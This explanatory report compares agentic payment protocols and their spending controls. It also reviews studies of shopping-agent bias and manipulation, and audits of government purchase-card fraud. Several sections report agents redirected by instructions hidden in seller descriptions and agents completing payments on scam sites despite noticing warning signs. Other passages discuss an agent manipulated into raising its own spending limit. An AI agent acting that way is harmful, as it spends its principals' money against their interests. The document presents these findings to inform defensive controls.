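7. The agent passes the token to the shop, which asks the provider to charge $45. The provider compares the request with the allowance and processes the payment.
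8. The shop creates the order and returns its number and a link for tracking it.

The shop calculates delivery and tax before anyone requests the token, so the token's limit can equal the final total. This avoids the earlier problem of a $46 authorisation becoming a $52 charge. Adyen, another payment provider, confirms in its guide *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* that the token fails if used for a higher amount, at another shop or in another session.

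| Change after the manager approves | Does the token stop it? |
|---|---|
| The shop tries to charge $52 | Yes, because the maximum is $45 |
| Another shop gets hold of the token | Yes |
| The shop first tries to use the token the next day | Yes, because it has expired |
| Someone replaces the pens with $45 of solvent | No, because the allowance doesn't list items |
| Someone changes the delivery address and the total stays at $45 | No, because the allowance has no delivery address |

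The last two changes are possible because the allowance identifies the checkout session by number, while AP2 uses a hash of the finished order. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, an agent can replace the whole list of items, or the address, until the order is complete without changing the session number. The software that sends the token should therefore compare the final order with the one the manager approved.

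A larger gap is that the agent's side sets the token's maximum. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to match the order total, so an agent that wrongly orders a $480 printer would request a $480 token. The token protects the office from a shop that overcharges, but not from its own agent. The office has to apply its $50 and $400 limits in the software that requests tokens, or on the card behind them. ACP keeps no monthly total, because each token covers only one order.

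### Retries, late shipments and refunds

ACP helps prevent duplicate orders when a page fails to load. The agent can attach a unique key to a request and reuse it when trying again, so the shop should recognise the retry. The shop also rejects attempts to complete an order that is already complete. However, the key is optional, and neither protection prevents a duplicate if the agent opens a new checkout session for the same pens.

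If the card hold lapses while the pens are out of stock, the one-time token has probably expired too. The agent would then have to get a new one, and the manager might have to approve the order again, which is inconvenient but gives the manager a chance to cancel.

The shop can stop an order for its own reasons. ACP includes standard messages for an excessive quantity, a restricted region and a required age check, so a shop could use the age-check message for the solvent. ACP also has a status for orders awaiting approval, but the checkout rules don't define who has to approve them, so the approver may not be the office's own manager.

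After the sale, the shop can send signed updates to the company that runs the agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* covers shipping, cancellation and refunds, and separates refunds to the original payment method from store credit, which is useful for budgets. If the office returns a $12 pack of pens for store credit, no money comes back to the card, so the office's software should not restore $12 of the agent's allowance. The office should ask for its own copy of these updates, since its accounts department doesn't automatically receive them.

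### Where ACP works today

Several payment firms have built parts of ACP, with restrictions. The token is in private preview, according to Stripe's guide. Adyen requires a security review of each agent platform. Its guide uses the September 2025 version of the protocol, although Stripe lists one from April 2026. Worldpay supports only guest card payments and doesn't offer 3-D Secure, an extra identity check by the card's issuer.

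Stripe's token also depends on an agreement between the businesses involved. *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API to manage relationships* (2026) describes software for creating and ending the agreements that let firms issue and process tokens. The agent's platform and the shops control these agreements, which restrict where an agent can shop, so an office that wants its agent to buy from only three suppliers still needs its own list.

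OpenAI narrowed its use of ACP to product discovery in March 2026, which gave shops more control over their checkouts. The office should therefore check that its agent and its pen shop can complete an ACP order, rather than rely on the specification.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several major retailers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. As in ACP, the agent's platform sends a cart to the shop, and the shop returns the prices and the status of the order. UCP is stricter than ACP about who places the order. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, an agent may fill the cart and choose the address, but must then hand the checkout over to a trusted screen, run by ordinary code, where the user reviews and places the order. The exception is a checkout that supports AP2 mandates.

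Without mandates, the manager would have to place every $45 order personally. That review would have prevented Operator's egg purchase, but for routine supplies it usually costs more than it saves.

UCP has no spending cap of its own. Payments go through a separate service, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay, and any cap belongs to that service or to the card. UCP has a field for the buyer's intent, such as "looking for a gift under $50", but the seller uses it only to decide what to show, so it doesn't stop a $60 order. Including a budget also shows the seller how much the buyer is prepared to spend.

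The choice of payment service can remove a control that the office expects. Stripe offers a payment method for UCP that handles cards and Apple Pay but cannot complete a Link payment, so an office that relies on Link's spending limits would need another way to pay or another checkout.

Several UCP rules help with physical goods:

- The shop can require the buyer to review an order, for example because it exceeds $500 or is a first purchase. The shop sets these conditions, so the office still needs its own approval threshold.
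- The platform may not complete an order by itself if the amounts don't add up. If the shop listed $36, $6 and $3 but gave a total of $54, the platform should reject the order or ask the buyer. A $9 "handling fee" that the shop included in the sum would pass.
- The shop can attach a safety warning that the platform must show beside the product and may not hide. A warning about the solvent would help a manager who is reviewing the order, but not one who signed a broad mandate last week.
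- The shop must send a confirmation email. This gives the office a record that doesn't depend on the agent's account of the purchase, provided a person receives it.

The checkout session expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time. This closes unfinished carts but doesn't limit how long the agent has permission to shop.

A shop can support UCP without letting agents pay unattended. Shopify storefronts advertise support for the 25 August 2026 version, but in *Checkout MCP*, Shopify's service for agents, the agent sends the buyer to the shop's own site to complete the purchase. UCP's payment rules are still developing. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026) report a payments council, formed in September, whose members include Adyen, Coinbase, PayPal and Stripe.

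### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Many shops will not support ACP or UCP soon, so agents will keep using websites designed for people. These sites often block automated visitors because they can't tell a customer's agent from a bot that copies prices or tests stolen cards. Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops make this distinction, working with Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites.

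The agent's developer registers with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website with the matching private key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes the shop responsible for checking the signature, though Cloudflare can do this on the shop's behalf.

Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes seven checks that Cloudflare makes. Cloudflare finds the signature, fetches the public key, checks the time, and checks that nobody has used the one-time code before. It then reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, reconstructs the signed text, and verifies the signature. In the paper's browsing example, the signature is valid for one hour and covers the website's name and the page address.

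None of the seven checks compares a price with a budget. A shop can let an agent browse and refuse to let it pay, but that is the shop's decision. If hidden text causes a registered agent to buy a $480 printer, the agent's signature is still valid. The protocol proves which agent made the request, but a separate control has to limit the purchase.

Visa publishes the specification and sample code for shops. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would allow all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard to pass a shop's bot filters. The setting would make purchases easier, but a shop that used it should keep its own checks on quantities, addresses and fraud.

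### Card-network tokens for agents

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay each give agents payment tokens for their own company's card network. These tokens can carry a limit the user sets, but the Trusted Agent Protocol's basic signature does not include one.

With Visa's service, the cardholder first registers a card for use by an agent. According to *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which connects developers to the service, the cardholder receives a one-time code by text or email and then creates a passkey. Visa then provides a token for that agent. When the user asks for a purchase, the passkey authenticates the instruction. The agent can enter the payment credentials in a shop's guest checkout, so the shop doesn't need a special connection for agents.

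The instruction includes a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. If the manager allowed $50 until Friday, the $45 pen order would pass. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, Visa executive Nelsen explained that Visa verifies the instruction, loads it into VisaNet, its payment network, and lets the transaction proceed if everything matches. This control is stronger than a maximum that only the agent's software checks.

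The agent's platform can also change an instruction, for example to raise the spending limit. Visa requires the update to include how and when the platform verified the customer. The office should ask whether a higher limit always needs a new passkey check. If the platform could reuse an old check, a manipulated agent might raise its own limit.

The payment network can check the amount charged more easily than the product bought. *Intelligent Commerce*, by the Visa subsidiary Cybersource, gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5, with good ratings, for at most $150. Visa can check that the charge is within $150, but the agent or the shop probably has to check the size and ratings.

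Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025. Mastercard describes tokens with controls on each transaction. It also describes data about the user's intent, which can include the basket, transaction limits and when the purchase is allowed. The shop receives this data and can keep it for disputes. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* advises shops with the most advanced connections to test whether they reject purchases outside the user's instructions. The shop therefore helps enforce those instructions, as it does the item rules in AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

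Network tokens also work in more places than an ACP token. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes KeyBanc analysts, who note that an agent can use a network token with any seller that accepts agent payments through Visa or Mastercard. This makes shopping easier, but an office that wants its agent to use only three paper shops has to add that restriction. An office with cards from both networks also has to set its limits twice because, according to AAIF, there is no open standard for limited credentials across networks.

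Visa's service has reached customers through ChatGPT, but other parts are at an earlier stage. For example, Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, which lets a business's agents submit instructions to Visa's platform, is labeled "pilot".

### x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created x402 for payments between programs. When an agent requests data, the server replies with payment instructions and the code 402, the web's standard code for "Payment Required". The agent pays, usually in stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request to get the data. Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which works similarly but also accepts cards.

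MPP can charge once or open a session. In a session on Tempo, the agent puts money into escrow and signs vouchers as it uses a service, so a $5 deposit should limit that session to $5. x402 relies more on the agent's wallet to limit spending. *SoK* found that, as of early 2026, x402 had early users and MPP was running on Tempo's main network.

If the agent uses the basic x402 exchange to pay $46 in stablecoins for a box of paper that never arrives, the office depends on the shop for a refund. The exchange has no step for the buyer to confirm delivery, and there is no card issuer to reverse the payment. It also has no standard way to handle a damaged box or a partial return. Card payments through MPP may keep the card's dispute rights, but MPP's escrow covers use of a service, not the arrival of a parcel.

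Escrow could work for goods if it released the money only after delivery. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, has proposed an agent protocol with escrow and dispute resolution, but *SoK* describes both features as forthcoming. For now, an office that buys physical goods should prefer a card payment with a clear right to dispute non-delivery.

### Comparing the controls

Only AP2 and Verifiable Intent have standard rules for particular items. An office that uses ACP, UCP or a network token still needs software that checks the products and the delivery address, and it needs to know whether the firms involved have built the checks properly. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms, with attacks that worked whichever model the agent used.

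The table compares what the protocols provide for, which may be more than a particular shop or payment firm supports.

| Protocol | Cap | Shop restriction | Item restriction | Approval | Expiry | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | Maximum for one order | One shop per token | None in the token | Buyer authorises payment in the agent's interface | Set for each token | Order updates and refunds |
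| UCP | None of its own | None beyond the shop running the checkout | None without AP2 | A person places the order, unless AP2 applies | Six hours by default for a checkout | Order details and confirmation email |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | None in the basic signature | The signature can name the website | None | None for the amount | Set for each signature | Signed web request |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Maximum in the instruction | Depends on the service | Product details are hard for the network to check | Passkey check of the instruction | Set in the instruction | Instruction with an identifying number |
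| Mastercard Agent Pay | Transaction limits | Available with Verifiable Intent | Basket data, or rules with Verifiable Intent | User authentication | Period set for the purchase | Intent data for disputes |
| x402 | Depends on the wallet | Depends on the wallet | None for goods | None required for each payment | Depends on the payment request | Proof of payment |
| MPP | Deposit limits a session | Depends on the wallet | None for goods | Depends on the wallet | Depends on the charge or session | Payment receipt |
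| AP2 | Per purchase and in total | List of permitted shops | Product identifiers | User approves an order or its conditions | Set in the mandate | Signed mandates and receipts |
| Verifiable Intent | Limits on amounts | List of permitted shops | Product identifiers | User's device signs | Up to 30 days for conditions | Linked signed records |

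## Can sellers steer an agent that stays within its limits?

None of these controls compares one seller with another. If the office's three approved shops sell the same box of paper for $46, $49 and $54, an agent with a $55 mandate can buy the $54 box. The office then pays $8 more than the lowest price, or $96 more a year if this happens every month.

A bad purchase may be the agent's own mistake, but sellers have an interest in what it buys, and they write much of what it reads before choosing. A genuine shop can also charge more than it quoted, and a fake one can take the money and send nothing.

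### Position, badges and descriptions

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products copied from Amazon, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick a good one for a customer with no particular requirements. For each of eight categories, including staplers and toilet paper, the researchers generated 500 pages and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Three models each made between 3,756 and 3,953 usable choices.

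The researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that the agent would otherwise pick with probability p, the new probability is

p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06, which raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3%. The table applies the same formula to other changes.

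| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The badge could offset a price increase of 92% for Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. Sonnet 4 would then be as likely to choose a $49.92 box of paper with the badge as the same box at $26 without it, and both prices are within the office's $55 mandate. These figures are probably extrapolations, because the researchers tested only moderate price changes. Following a badge can also be reasonable, because on a real site it may reflect good sales or few returns. The researchers assigned the badge at random, but the agents could not have detected that.

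Sellers can rewrite their product descriptions, though they can't award themselves a platform's badge. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite the description of one product at a time, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. About three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful raised the product's share by 23.6 points.

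Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Telling it to prioritise price as well made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position effect remained. The biases also persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so connecting to shops through ACP or UCP probably won't remove them.

A specific request should help more. The newest models in the experiment almost never broke an explicit requirement for a brand, colour or budget. An office that asks for 5,000 sheets of a particular paper leaves the seller much less room to influence the choice than one that asks for "something good for the printer".

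### Have newer models improved?

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a poster version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* A product's position still affected its chances of being chosen, in ways that differed by model. Sponsored tags still reduced those chances, and platform endorsements still raised them considerably. The poster gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether they were smaller than in earlier models.

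Two larger sets of experiments found similar influences. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. Order, price, ratings and persuasive messages shifted the agents' choices far more than people's. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the influence in money by showing a model two matched products, adding a sentence to one description, and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

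| Model | Strong claims of popularity | Expert recommendation | Low stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% to 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% to 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% to 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% to 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

At 12.9%, a popularity claim would be worth about $6 on a $46 box of paper. Most of these models are old, and each figure comes from only six pairs of headphones, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact percentages. Most claims had little effect on Jev, which outputs a probability for each option instead of text, but the strongest claim did affect its choices.

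Evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from tasks other than shopping. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare an original research design with a flawed copy. The models often picked the original when the two designs were presented in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects, even though it usually identified the flaw when it chose correctly. Extra reasoning may not help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones in four model families and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased, but its 30 test items may have been too few to detect a small improvement.

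Better models follow explicit instructions more reliably, but there is little reason to assume they have stopped favouring options because of their position. Such biases may matter most when the options are similar in quality. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a real brand beat an invented one 96.6% of the time when both products were good, but only 3.0% of the time when the real brand's product was worse.

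### The first offer

Some sellers will use their own agents to answer questions and make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated such a market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had instructions to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

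The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The best result was GPT-4.1's with contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The position of a business in the search results mattered much less for the stronger models.

More choice didn't help customers either. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as the value of a met need minus the price paid. When the agents could see 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so the test probably understates its ability.

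The businesses could also make false claims about credentials, popularity or competitors, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, but the strongest hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best but had some of the worst first-offer bias, so resistance to manipulation was a poor predictor of that bias.

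These were services, not shipped goods. An office can usually see the price of paper without asking for an offer, so the result matters more for a bulk order of chairs, where sellers may send quotes at different times. The office's software can collect quotes until a deadline, then give them to the agent together.

### Fake shops

A fake shop can satisfy a budget cap and a category code, and it can describe its nonexistent goods perfectly. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) describes one that posed as the supermarket chain ALDI and bought an advertisement at the top of a Google results page. Browser warnings offer limited protection. The paper cites a finding that Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

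In one study, agents with ordinary user requests visited rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops and investment schemes. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, completing the harmful final step in 11% of cases, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst at 35%. Agents made payments more readily than they gave away passwords or wallet details. Some noticed suspicious terms and went ahead anyway, treating the user's request as permission to accept them.

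All six models were relatively small or inexpensive, so the strongest models may do better. The test was also easier than real life in that every site showed a warning sign before payment, while many real scams become apparent only afterward. The researchers had to add the warning sign themselves in about half the cases.

When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each site was legitimate, they recognised 88% to 100% of the scams. DeepSeek recognised 98% but fell for 35% while shopping. The models could apparently spot most scams but didn't do so reliably while trying to finish a task. This is good evidence for checking a new shop in a separate step. A one-sentence warning in the shopping agent's instructions was less satisfactory because, although the agents fell for fewer scams, they also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

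The separate check will raise some false alarms. DeepSeek wrongly called 6% of legitimate sites scams. If one in 100 new shops is fake, it would flag about seven of every 100 new shops, and six of those seven would be genuine. An office that tries a new shop every few months can easily have a person look at the flagged shops.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more careful about sellers. In Fan, Shen and colleagues' *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents ran simulated online shops for a year and bought stock from suppliers, about a quarter of whom became fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of the 18 models but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first at avoiding fraud, made a middling profit.

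### Genuine sellers that charge too much

Checking a shop's identity doesn't protect a buyer from a genuine shop that overcharges. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested fraud detection on simulated payments by agents, using prices and failure rates from real payments for online services. Six of its 20 kinds of fraud involve a seller that is who it claims to be. The last column below lists ways a buyer of physical goods might catch each one.

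| What the seller does | Detected | Possible check for goods |
|---|---|---|
| Charges more than its listed price | 3% | Compare the charge with the final order |
| Charges one buyer more than others | 6% | Compare prices at other shops |
| Adds a fee for nothing | 0% | Require an itemised total |
| Reveals charges one step at a time | 43% | Compare the first price with the delivered total |
| Provokes repeat payments | 100% | Allow one order for each request |
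| Delivers a cheaper version | 4% | Inspect the parcel |

The detection software also flagged 6.5% of honest activity, so detection rates near that level are no better than chance. Each detection rate is uncertain by up to about 19 percentage points. Overcharging was hard to detect because honest prices also varied. In the simulation, 14.6% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote, and the software allowed differences of up to 45% to avoid too many false alarms.

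Shops selling goods normally fix the total at checkout, so the office can compare the charge with the order instead of guessing what a normal charge would be. Srivastava and Paul expect this to make overcharging easier to detect, though they have no data from such purchases. Visa's 15% tolerance would still let a seller charge $52.90 for a $46 order.

Human review was too expensive for payments this small. The median payment was $0.007, and the assumed cost of a review was $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detection system on the test payments cost $138, mostly for reviews, to protect $18 in payments. The cost fell below the value of the payments once the median payment reached about $0.05.

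A $46 box of paper is far above that point, but a $1 review of it would still cost more than the loss it prevents. At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewing orders individually at that price is worthwhile only for orders above about $119, so cheaper orders need automatic checks.

### Checks on the price and the seller

The most useful automatic check is a price comparison in ordinary code. The software collects the delivered price from each approved shop, converts it to a price per sheet, and rejects anything more than, say, 10% above the cheapest. With prices of $46, $49 and $54, the limit is $50.60, so the agent can buy from either of the first two shops. Code also won't miss a slightly cheaper product among otherwise identical ones, as GPT-4.1 did about 9% of the time.

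The price comparison should cover only shops the office trusts, because a fake shop can win by offering an impossibly low price. Comparing prices works poorly for goods that aren't identical. To choose among several chairs, the software can remove the badges and ask the agent twice, with the options in a different order each time. If the agent picks a different chair the second time, a person should decide.

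Seller history catches changes that a single comparison misses, but the office has to choose its reference price carefully. If a shop raises the price of paper by 3% a month, a rule that allows 5% more than the last order will never block the increase. The $46 box will cost $54.93 after six months, still within the $55 mandate. The software should also compare each price with the one the manager first approved. Srivastava and Paul recommend a reference from outside the transaction, such as the advertised price, because a seller can change that only by raising the price for every buyer.

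The agent may not use this history well by itself. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year.

A separate model can compare the cart with the original request if it is given both. Srivastava and Paul tested a model that read only the shopping agent's stated reasoning. It caught just 5% of cases in which the agent's stated intention didn't match its payment, because the mismatch was visible only in the payment record. The checker should receive the request, the items, the total and the seller's name, but not the seller's sales text, which could influence it too. It would catch an unrequested warranty, but it couldn't identify $54 as a high price for paper without the other shops' prices.

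Delaying payment until the goods arrive protects against fake shops and substituted products. For an office, the simplest way is to buy on account from an established supplier and pay the invoice after opening the box. A card hold gives less protection, since the shop usually collects the money when it ships the goods. Escrow services for agents can hold the money for longer, but someone has to decide when to release it. *SoK* describes designs that give this job to a separate evaluator agent, which a dishonest seller could try to manipulate. Delaying payment doesn't help with the $54 box, because it arrives on time and contains the paper the agent ordered.

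## What do company and government purchase cards show?

Employers faced most of these problems long before agents could shop. A purchase card is a payment card that an employer gives to an employee who buys supplies for work. US government agencies have used them since the late 1980s. In the 2014 financial year, federal staff used them to make 19.5 million purchases worth more than $17 billion. The controls are similar to those an office would put on an agent. Each card has a spending limit, and the bank can use shops' category codes to block purchases from certain kinds of shop. An approving official reviews the charges, and someone other than the cardholder confirms that the goods arrived.

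The approval and the confirmation are examples of separation of duties, where no one person controls a purchase from start to finish. In the office, a colleague might ask for headphones, which the manager approves, the agent orders and the receptionist unpacks. The colleague can still lie about why the headphones are needed, but then has to get them from a receptionist who expects to put them in the meeting room. This fails if two of these people collude, or if one signs without checking.

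### Frauds that employers discovered

*Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers, as described by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. The cases came from 143 countries and territories. The typical case lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. Three kinds of fraud in the report are closest to purchase card misuse.

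| Kind of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or inflated invoices, or invoices for personal purchases | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| False or inflated expense claims | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months |
| Theft or misuse of goods and other non-cash property | 23% | $75,000 | 12 months |

Expense fraud lasted the longest of the three and took money slowly, at about $1,900 a month. Small false claims are probably easy to overlook, just as the office could overlook one unneeded $46 box of paper a month.

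When the culprit worked in a purchasing department, the median loss was $120,000, and 83% of these cases involved corruption, such as a kickback from a supplier. A cap on each purchase does little to prevent this, because a buyer who takes kickbacks can overpay the supplier on every order without exceeding the cap.

Tips uncovered 43% of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions uncovered only 3%, but about half of the employers had no such monitoring, and the count excludes bad purchases that software blocked.

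ACFE also compared employers that had each of 18 controls with employers that didn't. The four below are the most relevant to purchasing.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by managers | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Active monitoring of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
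| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |

These are associations in a sample of detected cases, so they don't establish that surprise audits halve losses. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, so the sample overrepresents large frauds and excludes employers whose frauds went undetected. A control can also lower the median loss simply by exposing more small frauds. All 18 controls were associated with smaller losses, even rewards for whistleblowers, which suggests that part of the difference is due to how well the employers are run in general.

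Only 16% of employers with fewer than 100 employees carried out surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones. Yet the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest employers and $123,000 at the largest. This doesn't prove that controls like surprise audits fail, because large employers have more to steal, but a small office shouldn't expect to halve its losses by adding one.

The link between a fraud's duration and the loss is easier to accept, because a thief who keeps stealing takes more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. More than half of the employers recovered nothing.

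The survey also indicates how much separation of duties depends on people acting independently. The median loss was $55,000 when one culprit acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together.

### The 2008 audit of federal cards

The fraud survey covers only purchases that went wrong, so it can't show how often the controls work on ordinary purchases. To find that out, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, twice checked a random sample of purchases.

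GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) examined two random samples of 96 purchases each, made by federal staff between July 2005 and June 2006. One sample covered purchases over $50 and the other those over $2,500, the level at which stricter buying rules began. Auditors asked agencies to prove that someone had properly authorised each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods or services.

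The auditors' standard of proof was fairly lenient. For smaller purchases, they accepted an email from a responsible official, or a blanket permission for routine supplies if an official reviewed the charges later. As proof of receipt, they accepted another person's initials on a packing slip.

| Missing proof | Purchases over $50 (95% confidence interval) | Purchases over $2,500 (95% confidence interval) |
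|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% (8% to 23%) | 35% (26% to 45%) |
| Independent receipt | 34% (25% to 44%) | 30% (21% to 39%) |
| Either or both | 41% (31% to 51%) | 48% (38% to 58%) |

Larger purchases failed the authorisation test more often partly because the test was harder. Cardholders needed approval in advance and had to seek competing quotes or explain why they hadn't. Of the 34 large purchases that failed, 10 had no evidence of competition.

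The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the card programme, objected that some unauthorised purchases were still appropriate. That is a fair point, since a box of paper is just as useful without an emailed request. GAO replied that without authorisation an agency has no adequate assurance that a purchase was valid. The 41% is best read as the share of purchases that an agency could not have shown to be valid. The auditors did not design the work to measure the amount of fraud.

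Agencies could not account for 458 of the 1,058 items checked, which staff had bought with the cards and which included laptops and cameras. That total probably makes the problem look worse than it was, because 256 of the missing items were parts of 16 computer servers that the Army had bought for over $1.5 million. Without that purchase, agencies failed to account for 202 of 802 items, or 25%. The items were not a random sample, so these rates may not hold for all card purchases.

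In one case, a Navy cardholder's order for over $900 of general office supplies included a $400 camera and a $200 iPod. The cardholder, the approving official and the requester didn't remember requesting or receiving the iPod, and the Navy couldn't find either item. At the Postal Service, a postmaster used a card to pay for two internet dating services for 15 months. These were the only charges on the monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one.

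A tyre subcontractor charged a Forest Service purchase card 91 times, for a total of $115,000, and neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed for nine months. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days of a charge, so the agency could recover only $39,000 that way. An office that reviews its agent's purchases once a quarter could also lose its right to dispute some of them.

### Missing paperwork and fraud

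The second audit, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), looked at purchases of up to $3,000 in the 2014 financial year. The auditors drew a random sample of 300 from more than 17 million, with 100 from the Department of Defense, 100 from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and 100 from other agencies.

The auditors estimated that 22% of purchases had incomplete paperwork. The receipt was missing or inadequate for 6%, the original request or advance approval for 12%, and the approving official's later sign-off for 11%. Some purchases had more than one of these problems. In several cases, the official approved the purchase only after the auditors had asked to see the approval.

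Far fewer purchases were actually wrong. The auditors estimated that 2% were improper, meaning that staff should not have made them or paid the wrong amount. They found five in the sample:

- a $2.00 charge that an official approved by mistake;
- one split purchase;
- uniform items that the person who wanted them had bought, instead of the cardholder;
- two purchases for which the agency had no documents at all.

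The auditors could not rule out fraud in the two undocumented purchases, but they found no sign of it in the other 298. If the sample had been simple random, this result would put the rate of detectable fraud below about 1% at 95% confidence, which would still allow up to 170,000 fraudulent purchases among the 17 million made each year.

The controls may have improved a great deal between the two audits, and agencies had introduced new training and monitoring by the second. But the audits covered different price ranges and tested different documents. The most comparable figure is the failure rate for independent receipt, which was 34% in the first audit and 28% in the second. The margins of error overlap, so there may have been no improvement.

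VA's online system, which tracked each purchase from start to finish, seems to have helped with the paperwork. Only 13% of VA's purchases had incomplete documents, and VA could produce the request or advance approval for every purchase in its sample.

Enforced limits can restrict what employees buy even when the paperwork is incomplete. Of the 60 purchases with incomplete paperwork, 11 were made with cards that pay for employees' public transport. These purchases failed the audit because no official formally approved the charges afterwards. But the cards work only with a few kinds of transport business and have a monthly limit equal to the employee's travel benefit, so an employee could have bought little except tickets.

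### What inspectors have found since

Audits still often find missing documents. *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*, from the Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG), found no supporting documents for 252 of the 890 repair payments it checked, or 28%. VA's inspector general examined about $322.5 million of drug purchases that hospital staff had made on the open market with their cards (VA OIG, 2026). Before buying there, staff were supposed to document that they had tried the main contracted supplier and looked for a good price, but they didn't always do so. The problem continued in the last three months of 2025.

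Cardholders also repeatedly split purchases, dividing one need into parts that are each small enough to stay under a limit. The Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* describes a $5,483 order that VA staff split into $2,800 of keys and $2,683 of locks, bought from the same seller seven minutes apart. Of the 139 purchases that the inspector general sampled there, 35 were splits that avoided both the limit and the competitive bidding required above it. In April 2026, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* reported several more cases of city staff splitting purchases to get around their limits.

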